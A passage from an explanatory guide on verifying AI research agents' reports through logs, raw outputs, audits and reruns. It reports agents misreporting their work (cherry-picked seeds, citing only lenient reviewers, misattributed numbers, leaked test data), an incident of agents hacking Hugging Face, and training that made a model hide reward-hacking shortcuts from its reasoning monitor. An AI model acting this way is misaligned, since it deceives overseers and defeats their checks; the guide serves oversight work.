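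David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". For example, the agent appeared to have picked its five main personality traits by hand, and some results did not extend to ten. Africa also found the prose "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done and found. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The organisers had already asked the agents to rewrite both papers because the first versions were inscrutable.

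Nguyen nevertheless praised the second paper for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, though the paper overstated some of them. An honest report can still be unhelpful to the person who has to act on it.

The hedging built up through revision. Each agent could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. Over 15 rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although both finished with more than half of their credits unspent and could have used them to redesign their experiments or start again with a new idea. The AI reviewers had raised many of the same serious problems as the human experts, but they also raised so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight.

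In their final reports, both agents cited their most lenient reviewer, an automated tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. The other tools and the subagent had been much more critical. It was true that an external reviewer had recommended acceptance, but saying so was misleading in the same way as reporting only the best of 20 seeds. If a report mentions a favourable review, the agenda-setter should ask how many reviews there were and read the most critical one.

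Negative conclusions can go beyond the evidence too. The second agent tried several signals from inside the tabular model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". It would be a similar leap to conclude from the failure of changes A, B and C that training cannot make a model less deceptive. In the same paper, the agent claimed that its alternative method beat two established ones, but it had written its own version of at least one of them, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original.

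Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covers two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves, and are co-authors of the study. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and the team says this could have affected its interpretation. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

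The agents' own reviewers also complained about the prose, so prejudice against AI writing is unlikely to explain the complaints. One reviewer criticised "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

### Writing the headline from the table

The best protection against a slanted headline is to write your own before reading the agent's. Some medical trials do this formally. In *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement*, a statistician gave the trial's writing committee the results with the treatments labelled only A, B and C. The committee agreed in writing on what the results would mean under each possible labelling, and only then learned which treatment was which. *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy* used a similar procedure and also set out in advance how to interpret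 the possible outcomes.

An agenda-setter can use a shorter version:

1. Get the results table without the report. It should show every change and test set, the number of runs behind each figure, and the standard errors. If possible, have a script replace the names of the changes with neutral labels.
2. Write one sentence that answers the original question and includes the main number and its uncertainty. Write down what you would do next.
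3. Restore the names and read the executor's headline.
4. For every difference between the two sentences, find the figure in the table that supports the executor's wording.
5. If the executor's version would lead to a different decision, ask the executor to justify it or change it.

The agenda-setter might summarize the table for changes A, B and C as "No change made a measurable difference to honesty; the averages were between −0.1 and +0.1 points, with a margin of error of up to 0.35." The first of the agent's three possible summaries instead names a winner and uses the best scores. The second reports only one of the four test sets. Either difference is a good reason to ask a question before paying for a larger model.

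The agent may have a good answer. For example, it would be right to lead with test set 3 if the plan had named that as the main measure. If the report is so hedged that the agenda-setter can't find a headline to compare, they should ask the agent for one sentence with a number in it.

The comparison takes a few minutes and no computing, but someone who receives dozens of reports a day will probably do it only before committing a lot of money. Another model could write the first sentence if it's given the table but not the report. Both medical trials compared treatments for patients, so they don't show how much the procedure improves an interpretation. If the executor left runs out of the table or attached a number to the wrong experiment, a headline written from the table will repeat the mistake, and reviewers who see only the text are no more likely to catch it.

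## Reading the full logs

Someone who writes a headline from the executor's table still depends on what the executor put in it. If the agent reduced 20 runs of change B to one row of best scores, a reader can't recover the other scores from the table. The log should contain them, because it records what the agent did, whether or not the agent reported it.

### What a complete log contains

A log is complete enough to check for selection if a stranger could list every run from it. For each run, that takes:

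- the command that started it, with the settings, the seed and the time
- the version of the code and the data files it used
- how it ended, including crashes and runs that the agent stopped early
- every score it produced on the training, validation and test sets

The log should also include the agent's plan, every change to the plan with its date, and any reasoning the agent wrote along the way. Luo and colleagues required something close to this for their experiment on choosing candidates by test score, where every attempt went into a version-controlled log with its plan, code and scores. Version control keeps old copies of a file, so a reader can compare a plan rewritten after the results with the original.

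The software that runs the agent should produce this record automatically. Many agents also keep a research diary, which is worth reading, but the agent decides what goes into it, so it is another report. Agents are also unreliable at keeping the records themselves. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* listed the required records, but nearly all the submissions had gaps in them. A lab must also store its logs where the executor cannot edit them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, underlines the need for this precaution.

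### Counting the runs

Starting from the commands that launched the runs is better than starting from the report. Someone who starts from the report will look in the log for the reported numbers and usually find them, because most of them are real, but is more likely to overlook runs that the report left out.

In the 60-run example, a short script could search the logs for the training and scoring commands and find 60 launches and 240 scores. The reader then marks which scores the report used. The reported gain of 1.5 points for change B is based on only four of its 80 scores, the highest on each test set. The other 76 average 0.03 points above the unchanged model. If the agent had chosen scores without regard to the results, the two averages would be about the same. A gap this large is probably the clearest evidence of selective reporting that a log can provide.

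An agent should give a reason for every run it discards, and the timing of that reason matters. Excluding a run because the disk filled up before there was any score is not selection by result. But if the agent sees a low test score and then excludes the run because the seed "looks unstable", it has probably selected by result, even if the explanation is sincere. The reader can check whether the agent applied the same rule to runs that scored well. For example, if it dropped three low-scoring runs because their training loss jumped, the reader can search the high-scoring runs for the same jump.

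Changes to the plan are harder to count. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rubric of 22 questions for auditing research agents' logs, several of which concern selection. The table lists five in plainer words.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent change the plan after a bad result? | Dated versions of the plan | A narrower test or a dropped condition, with no bug to explain it |
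| Had the abandoned version already produced results? | Scores from before the change | Finished runs that the report doesn't mention |
| Did the agent update the plan truthfully? | The old and new versions side by side | A new plan written as if it had been the plan all along |
| Did the agent run everything it had planned? | The plan next to the launch commands | A planned experiment with no launch |
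| Did the agent's own doubts reach the report? | Its reasoning and notes to itself | A doubt in the log and a confident sentence in the report |

The rubric makes an exception for changes that fix a demonstrated error, because agents fix bugs all the time and a reader who treated every change of plan as suspicious would have too many to investigate. Counting the runs takes minutes, but judging the reasons for changes can take much longer. Neither step confirms that a reported number came from the run it is attached to. The reader can check that only against the raw outputs.

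### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues tested how much the logs help a language model detect faults in research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked at four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing metrics, and post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing the test results. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The model judged whether the fault was present and explained its answer. It received a description of the task, rules for detecting that fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

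The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The table separates the faulty projects the auditor caught from the sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
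| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Access to the logs and code more than doubled the auditor's detection rate for post-hoc selection, from 32% to 67%, and barely changed the false alarm rate. This makes sense because the discarded results are in the logs but not in the paper. The auditor still missed a third of the selected results, even though it had all the evidence.

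The two systems seldom or never produced some of these faults on their own, so the researchers inserted them by hand. To create leaked test data, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in the course of the work, and the biggest improvement in the table is for leaked test data. Post-hoc selection isn't among the researchers' examples of inserted faults, so its figures may be more realistic.

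The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the test can't show how much each one helped. The auditor was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, and a current model would probably do better on the same projects. That is less certain for the work of current agents, since their faults may be harder to spot.

The auditor had another advantage that most readers lack, because it knew which fault to look for. Someone who wants to check for all four has to run four audits, and each can raise a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that a completely sound project gets at least one is

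1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 77%

If the false alarms tend to fall on the same projects, the chance is lower, but still at least 42%, the rate for easy benchmarks alone.

### What a flag is worth

Half of the projects in this test were faulty. An agenda-setter's projects may be faulty much less often. If so, most flags will be wrong even if the auditor works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose that one project in ten is faulty and a lab audits 1,000 of them. The auditor catches 78 of the 100 faulty projects. It also flags 30% of the 900 sound ones, which is 270. Only 78 of the 348 flags are right, or about 22%. Of the 652 projects it clears, 630 are sound, or about 97%. If b is the share of projects that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the share of flags that are right is

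d·b ÷ (d·b + f·(1 − b))

| Share of projects that are faulty | Flags per 1,000 projects | Flags that are right | Cleared projects that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 348 | 22% | 97% |
| 50% | 542 | 72% | 76% |
| 90% | 735 | 96% | 26% |

The audit reduces the share of faulty projects among those the lab accepts from 10% to about 3%. That is useful, though less impressive than the 97% figure suggests, because 90% of the projects were sound to begin with. A person who follows up only the flagged projects reads about a third of the logs and can find 78% of the faulty projects. A flag alone isn't enough reason to reject a result, but the auditor also explains its answer, which gives the person a place to start reading.

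An audit of the paper alone would be only slightly better than picking projects at random. At the rates for post-hoc selection, and with one project in ten affected, it would flag 257 of every 1,000 projects. Only 32 of those flags, or about 12%, would be correct, compared with 10% for random picks. If the audit also covered the logs and code, 22% of its flags would be correct.

A lab's place in the table depends on how strictly it defines a fault. In Anthropic's August study, a monitor flagged 2.4% of methods for cheating, while Fei and colleagues' judge found overclaiming and concealed negative results in 78.1% of its records. Before relying on an automatic audit, an agenda-setter can get a rough estimate of the fault rate by having someone closely read 20 randomly chosen logs.

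### Checking the work while the agent runs

An audit of a finished log can stop the agenda-setter from trusting a bad report, but by then the agent has used the computing time. Siow and colleagues built one auditor for finished logs and another that intervenes while the agent is still working. Both look for 14 kinds of "research integrity violation", such as presenting known ideas as new or leaving out unfavourable results.

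For finished logs, a model called the Analyzer reads one segment at a time and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, its constraints and all the results so far, including those from failed runs. It applies the rubric to each experiment, plan, claim and use of a source, and proposes violations with the line numbers of the evidence. A second model, the Verifier, checks each proposal against those lines and then searches the log for anything the Analyzer missed. Ordinary code makes sure the Analyzer has covered every segment. The Analyzer runs on GLM-5.3 and the Verifier on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because models tend to favour their own output.

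To test this auditor, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 logs that averaged about 800 steps each. Of the auditor's findings, 87% matched a violation the researchers had marked, and it found 83% of the marked violations. F1, which combines these two measures, was 85.2%. Without the findings from the Verifier's search for omissions, the auditor would have found only 39% of the violations. A model that goes through a log once and lists the problems is therefore likely to miss many of them.

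Siow and colleagues then audited 300 new runs, covering 50 tasks and six combinations of model and agent software. They found 3,964 violations, and 299 of the runs had at least one. In the most common kind, with 1,541 cases, the report misdescribed work the agent had actually done.

In one of these cases, an agent combined several image classifiers to recognise plant diseases. To check whether its choice of classifiers was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. One classifier appeared in 38 of the resamples, another in 25 and another in 22. The agent later added a fourth classifier and didn't repeat the test. In its report, it wrote that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, and described the selection as validated. Only one classifier had appeared that often. Someone reading only the report would have had no reason to doubt the claim,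 but could have checked it against the three counts in the log.

The total of 3,964 violations makes the situation look worse than it is, because a citation with the wrong year counts the same as an invented experiment. The researchers also made some violations easy so that they could observe them, for instance by leaving the test answers where the agents could open them and by not enforcing the time limits. Still, if nearly every log contains a violation, it is more useful to ask an auditor which violations would change the conclusion than whether a log contains any.

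The version that works during the run has only the Analyzer, which reads the log as it grows. A program called the Supervisor passes the Analyzer's findings to the agent at the next opportunity. When the agent tries to finish, the Supervisor keeps the session open until the Analyzer has read the remaining steps, so the agent can still correct its report.

The researchers repeated 60 of the runs with this check in place. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4. The improvement was largest in open-ended research projects. Of the 328 violations avoided, 198 were false or misused citations or misdescriptions of the agent's own work. These are mostly faults in the write-up, which an agent can correct without rerunning anything.

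In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with the check ended with more violations than the run without it. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those eight runs and found that the Analyzer had missed 85% of them. For another 10%, time ran out before the feedback reached the agent, and the agent only partly repaired the rest. The agents seldom ignored or rejected feedback, so the main weakness was detection. Some violations are visible only in the complete log. For example, nobody can tell whether an agent will leave out a failed run until the report is finished.

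The measured improvement may overstate the real one, because the researchers counted the remaining violations with their auditor for finished logs, whose Analyzer uses the same model and rubric as the one that gave the feedback. Rewording a claim to satisfy one Analyzer may also satisfy the other without fixing the problem. The Verifier uses a different model, which offers some protection. The tests also covered only general-purpose agents, on tasks mainly from machine learning and mathematics. Siow and colleagues still recommend human review when the stakes are high.

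### When the log is too long to read

Human review is slow. Kirgis and colleagues report in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs behind two papers. Even at ten seconds a step, reading one of the 800-step logs in Siow and colleagues' test would take more than two hours, and people who supervise several agents don't have that time.

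If another model reads the log, the person setting the agenda still gets a summary, and that model also has to choose which runs to list, which anomalies to mention and which words to use.

An AI model used to read the logs may also accept the agent's claims too readily. METR's investigators used AI models similar to the ones under investigation to help analyse the agents' records from the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said this analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous". A log that includes the agent's reasoning also includes its justification for many of the questionable steps, and a model that reads the steps and the justification together may accept the justification.

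Whoever chooses the questions can limit this problem by asking for lists instead of verdicts. "List every run that produced a score, give the line number, and mark the runs that the report leaves out" is a better request than "Was the reporting fair?" A script can check the number of runs, and a person can look up a sample of the entries. If a tenth of the entries in a long list are wrong, checking 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

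Someone with time for only a few pages of the log should probably read those between the last score and the first draft of the report, because the agent decides what to include there. The pages around any change of plan are the next most useful.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

A log can include the agent's reasoning only if the agent wrote it down. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

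The institute measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best of the earlier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Picking the highest of 20 scores takes far less thought than either, so an agent could easily do it without leaving a written trace. The absence of reasoning in the log about which scores to report is therefore only weak evidence that the agent didn't select them.

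Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words related to hacking, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

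If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, though it was probably cheating more.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

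A lab that audits its agents' logs could make the same mistake by training agents on the auditor's findings, which may produce agents that admit less in their logs. Feedback during a run, as in Siow and colleagues' system, doesn't change the model, so it shouldn't have this effect unless the lab also trains on the findings.

An agent's actions are harder to leave out of the record than its reasoning. An agent can pick the best of 20 scores without mentioning it, but it needs 20 runs to get those scores, and a complete log will include the commands that launched them.

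## Checking numbers against the raw outputs

The launch commands in a log can show that the agent trained the model 20 times with change B, but not whether the scores in its report are right. The reader can check those scores by recomputing them from the raw outputs.

### Recomputing one claim

Checking a number takes up to four steps:

1. Pick a claim that the next decision depends on.
2. Find the run or runs that produced it. The agent can name the file, but use the log to confirm that the run had the settings the report describes.
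3. Recompute the number from the per-question scores, with a script that the executor didn't write.
4. If the decision is expensive, rerun the experiment.

Suppose the report gives change B a score of 71.5% on test set 1, where the unchanged model scores 70%. The agent points to a file with scores for 400 answers, 286 of which count as honest. Redoing the division would confirm the 71.5%, but the log shows that the file comes from a single seed, and the average across all 20 files for change B is only 70.1%.

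The reader can also check the answers behind the scores. If the grading program counts a refusal to answer as honest, every score will be too high, and recomputing the averages will repeat the mistake. Reading 20 of the model's answers next to their grades takes a few minutes and may reveal it.

Rerunning the code with the same seed shows whether it produces the reported result, give or take small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic. It doesn't show whether the result depended on a lucky seed, which requires rerunning with fresh seeds.

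### Real numbers from the wrong source

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in the *Into the Unknown* papers were real but attributed to the wrong run, metric or experiment.

The AI judge made 540 judgements across several criteria. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced back to recorded results, but only 1% of the checks for results typed into the code. Many failures involved claims that were close to correct. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. The judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks, which may be too low, since AI auditors often miss it even with the full logs.

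The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but described something else, and six were nowhere in the files. Misattributed numbers were therefore 47 of the 53 unsupported ones in the sample, and about four in five after adjusting for how the researchers drew it. The agent didn't necessarily invent the six missing numbers. Some came from earlier papers, and the agent may have worked out others while writing and never saved them.

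| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's score |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or a different measure of error |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error for a different condition |
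| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The error in the second row is probably the most dangerous for an agenda-setter, because they would credit a new method with the old method's performance. The third row includes the mistake in the change B example, where one seed's score was used instead of the average.

Both people who labelled the numbers were study authors. They worked without seeing the results of the automatic check they were testing. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke their written rules. All the papers came from one benchmark, so the share of misattributed numbers could be quite different elsewhere.

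If most unsupported numbers are real, searching the agent's files for each reported number will catch few of them. A program that did this accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's samples and 95% in the other. Agents' files contain so many numbers that when the researchers deliberately altered the reported values, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. Because the agent can nearly always show that a number exists, the reader should ask which run produced it.

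Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found the same kind of error in financial analysis. They asked three agents 540 questions about company filings, including how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filings, but it is the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Of the numbers that failed any of the study's checks, 68–82% had this type of error, depending on the agent. The definition is broad enough to include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and without those cases the range falls to 54–72%. Most of the agents' numbers were fine, and 5–15% of all the numbers scored had this error.

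### How a program can trace a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same answer every time and a reader can see how it reached that answer.

The checker extracts numbers from the paper and looks for them in the result files that the agent's programs wrote. It doesn't search the agent's notes or code, or the paper, because a number the agent typed itself isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. Any entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number is a candidate match.

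For each candidate, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's label and file path:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in the two together × words around the number in the paper)

Suppose there are eight relevant words around the number and five in the label. If three words appear in both, there are ten distinct words, and the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.34. If only one word appears in both, the score is 1 ÷ √(12 × 8), or 0.10, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12.

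A number could still match a plausible label by coincidence, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, each made by slightly changing the number in the original sentence. For 0.8749, the decoys include 0.8747 and 0.8751. The checker certifies the real number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a match score of 0.38, and certified it. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human labels matched the checker's decision in both cases.

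Of the 211 results with human labels, the checker certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The word comparison did the most to filter out misattributed numbers. The decoys did little to filter those out, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 19% to 1%.

The checker's main weakness is its coverage. It certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Of the 126 labelled results it didn't certify, people could trace 80, so someone who treated "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong 63% of the time. The checker often misses a good number because the sentence contains several numbers, which dilutes the match, or because the agent labelled its result files vaguely, so a failure to certify may not mean the agent was dishonest.

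Such a tool is best used to reduce how much a person has to check. The researchers ran it on 99 papers, with an average of 147 checkable numbers each. At 23% coverage, it would settle about 34 numbers in an average paper and leave 113 for a person to check. It could not process another 33 papers, nearly all because the agents' files were too large or took too long to search.

The share of certified numbers was 76% for GPT-6 Astra, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four papers. The checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers whether they came from Sol or from the other agents, so differences in file format probably don't explain the gap.

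Only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers were certified, even though the AI judge rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three checks of this kind to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 may get its headline numbers right while much of the rest is harder to trace. That possibility is a good reason to check a few numbers besides the headline ones.

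### When the code does and doesn't reproduce the number

Rerunning the code is a stronger test than searching the files, and agents' papers often fail it. *ScientistOne*, a Google study (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), reran the solutions behind 12 papers from each of five research systems and compared the new scores with the reported ones. The scores matched in only five of the 12 papers by The AI Scientist v2 and five of the 12 by AutoResearchClaw.

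One paper by The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a way of distributing language models across GPUs, but that score came from a side experiment. The solution it submitted scored 22.79. The component that writes the paper receives summaries from every stage of the project, and in four of the seven mismatches it reported a score from a different version of the solution. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although one of the four reported scores was 4.7% too low.

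AutoResearchClaw's failures had more innocent causes. Some of its programs crashed because the system hadn't included the helper files they needed with the solution, and in other cases the system had used a slightly different version of the scoring program. A failed rerun is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the report was false.

Google's own system, ScientistOne, had the best results, with scores that matched in all 12 papers. While writing, it tags every sentence that contains a number with the log line the number came from. A program then compares each number with its log line, and 627 of 639 numbers passed. This makes a reader's second step almost effortless. But the program compares only the numbers, so it could pass a tag that points to the wrong run. It also allows a difference of 5%, which on a score of 70% is 3.5 points, more than twice change B's supposed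 gain.

A rerun proves little if the program can read its old results from a file. *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce published science, guards against this by deleting all generated outputs, rebuilding the project from the submitted files and running it without internet access. *ReproBridge* (2026) uses an auditor that traces each value to its place in the outputs, the record of the run and the script that generated it. Where possible, the auditor also confirms that it is looking at the version the agent ran by comparing file hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone edits a file.

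Even a successful rerun shows only that the code produces the number, not that the code does what the report says. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and could audit only 96. In 79 of the others, a dataset or saved model was unavailable, and the rest lacked the code or the accompanying report. The paper classed these as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

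In 28 of the 96, they found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code. Some repositories had more than one.

| Kind of inconsistency | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The method works differently from its description | 10 |
| Test data or answers leaked into training or tuning | 7 |
| The code doesn't use the settings in the report | 4 |
| The method is missing from the code | 4 |
| Part of the method is in the code but never runs | 1 |
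| The agent typed results into the code | 1 |
| Other, such as undocumented settings or missing software | 6 |

As in *Into the Unknown*, invention was rare. The researchers found one case of typed-in results and no made-up datasets. More often, the agent changed the method without updating the description. One report credited a particular kind of extra input with cutting error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. An agenda-setter who believed the report might have funded further work on the wrong idea.

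The researchers could reproduce the reported numbers for 33 of the 96 repositories, but eight of those 33 (24%) still contained an inconsistency, compared with 20 of the 63 (32%) whose numbers they couldn't reproduce. In this small sample, a successful rerun was only weak evidence that the report described the method correctly. Someone also has to read the code, or at least the part that implements the main idea.

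The study's automatic auditor, ReAgent, caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. It was right 78% of the time, but a tool that approved every repository would have been right 71% of the time. ReAgent was better at recognising why a rerun had failed. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24, and the rerun reached only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent recorded the test as blocked instead of marking the reported score as false.

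### How many runs to check

A script can count the questions behind all 240 scores in the 60-run example. Checks that need a person's judgement or a new training run take too long to repeat 60 times, so the agenda-setter can do them on a random sample of the runs.

Six of the 60 runs used the truncated test file, which leaves 54 good ones. The chance that ten random runs are all good is

(54 ÷ 60) × (53 ÷ 59) × … × (45 ÷ 51) = 32%

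So a sample of ten includes at least one faulty run 68% of the time. The table gives the same chance for other cases.

| Runs checked (of 60) | 1 faulty run | 3 faulty runs | 6 faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% |

Spot checks find common faults but tend to miss rare ones. Missing a rare fault is often acceptable, because one bad run out of 20 seldom changes an average much. It matters more if the agent reports only the best run, since a single faulty score could then be the headline number. The reader should always check the headline number and check a random sample of the rest.

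These figures also assume that the reader recognises every faulty run they look at. If they notice the fault only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the six faulty runs with a sample of ten falls from 68% to 41%. Reading ten runs carefully is therefore better than skimming 15. Once the reader finds one truncated file, they should stop sampling and have a script check every run for the same fault.

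Concentrating on the runs behind the recommendation can also help. If all six faulty runs belong to change B, a random sample of ten of its 20 runs has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. If only two belong to B, the chance is 76%.

Sampling also works for the numbers in a report. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, roughly a quarter to a third of the results lacked support. If a quarter of the numbers in a report are unsupported, checking ten at random will find at least one of them about 94% of the time. So an agenda-setter can learn quite quickly whether a report has a widespread problem.

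This arithmetic doesn't hold if the executor chooses the sample. An agent that knows about the truncated files could offer ten of the 54 good runs, and the reader would find nothing wrong. Even an honest agent, asked for ten examples, may well pick runs that finished cleanly and are easy to explain, which are less likely to be faulty than the average run.

The agenda-setter should number the runs using the launch commands in the log, then pick ten with a random number generator after the agent has handed over its files. If the agent learns the selection earlier, it can tidy up only those ten.

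### The antidepressant trials that journals left out

In medicine, for example, the complete set of results can look very different from the published part. To use a trial in seeking approval for a drug, a company must register it with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify the methods in advance. The company later submits the results with the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians re-analyse, but doctors mostly see what appears in journals.

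*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal reports with FDA files on trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared to have positive results, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files.

Most of the difference came from 22 trials with negative or questionable results that nobody had published. Another 11 such trials appeared in journals as though they had succeeded. Nine of those 11 articles omitted the planned main result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. The average benefit of the drugs over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high.

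Recomputing the numbers in the journal articles would not have revealed the 22 unpublished trials, because those trials had no articles. Similarly, an agenda-setter who recomputes only the numbers in an agent's report will miss any runs the report omits, so they need the raw outputs of every run.

The FDA had the complete set of trial results, but doctors still got a distorted picture. Access helps only if someone compares the full results with the published ones and tells the people who rely on them. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the authors, the companies or the journals were responsible for the missing trials, but they could still measure the bias.

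Journal reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, covered four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials without positive results, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. The researchers think that new rules on registering trials and reporting their results played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. The 47% figure is based on only 15 trials.

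### Problems that raw outputs cannot reveal

Raw outputs can be incomplete, just as a report can. If the agent deleted the results of a run or never saved them, the reader can't recompute the numbers from that run. The log may still contain the command that launched it, so the reader needs the log as well as the outputs. If the agent ran something outside the system that keeps the log, the computing bill may be the only trace.

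The files can also be wrong. The executor's own programs usually write them, so a program that is faulty or written to deceive could save scores that no model achieved. An average recomputed from those scores would still match the report. Rerunning the experiment from a clean copy would expose the false scores, but not a fault in the test questions or the grading program.

Raw outputs also can't show that the agent chose a good experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say the same of their checker, which can confirm where a number came from but not that the experiment was sound. In the 60-run example, suppose the four test sets contain only trivia questions, but the agenda-setter cares about whether the model lies about its own actions. All 240 scores could be correct and complete and still give little evidence about that kind of lying.

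## Commissioning a second, independent summary

An agenda-setter can commission a second account of the whole experiment from an independent summarizer, a person or model that works from the logs and raw outputs without relying on the executor's report. The summarizer has to say what the test questions were about, and so might notice that the test sets contain only trivia questions, which recomputing all 240 scores would not reveal. The agenda-setter can then ask about any specific differences between the two accounts.

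### What makes a summarizer independent

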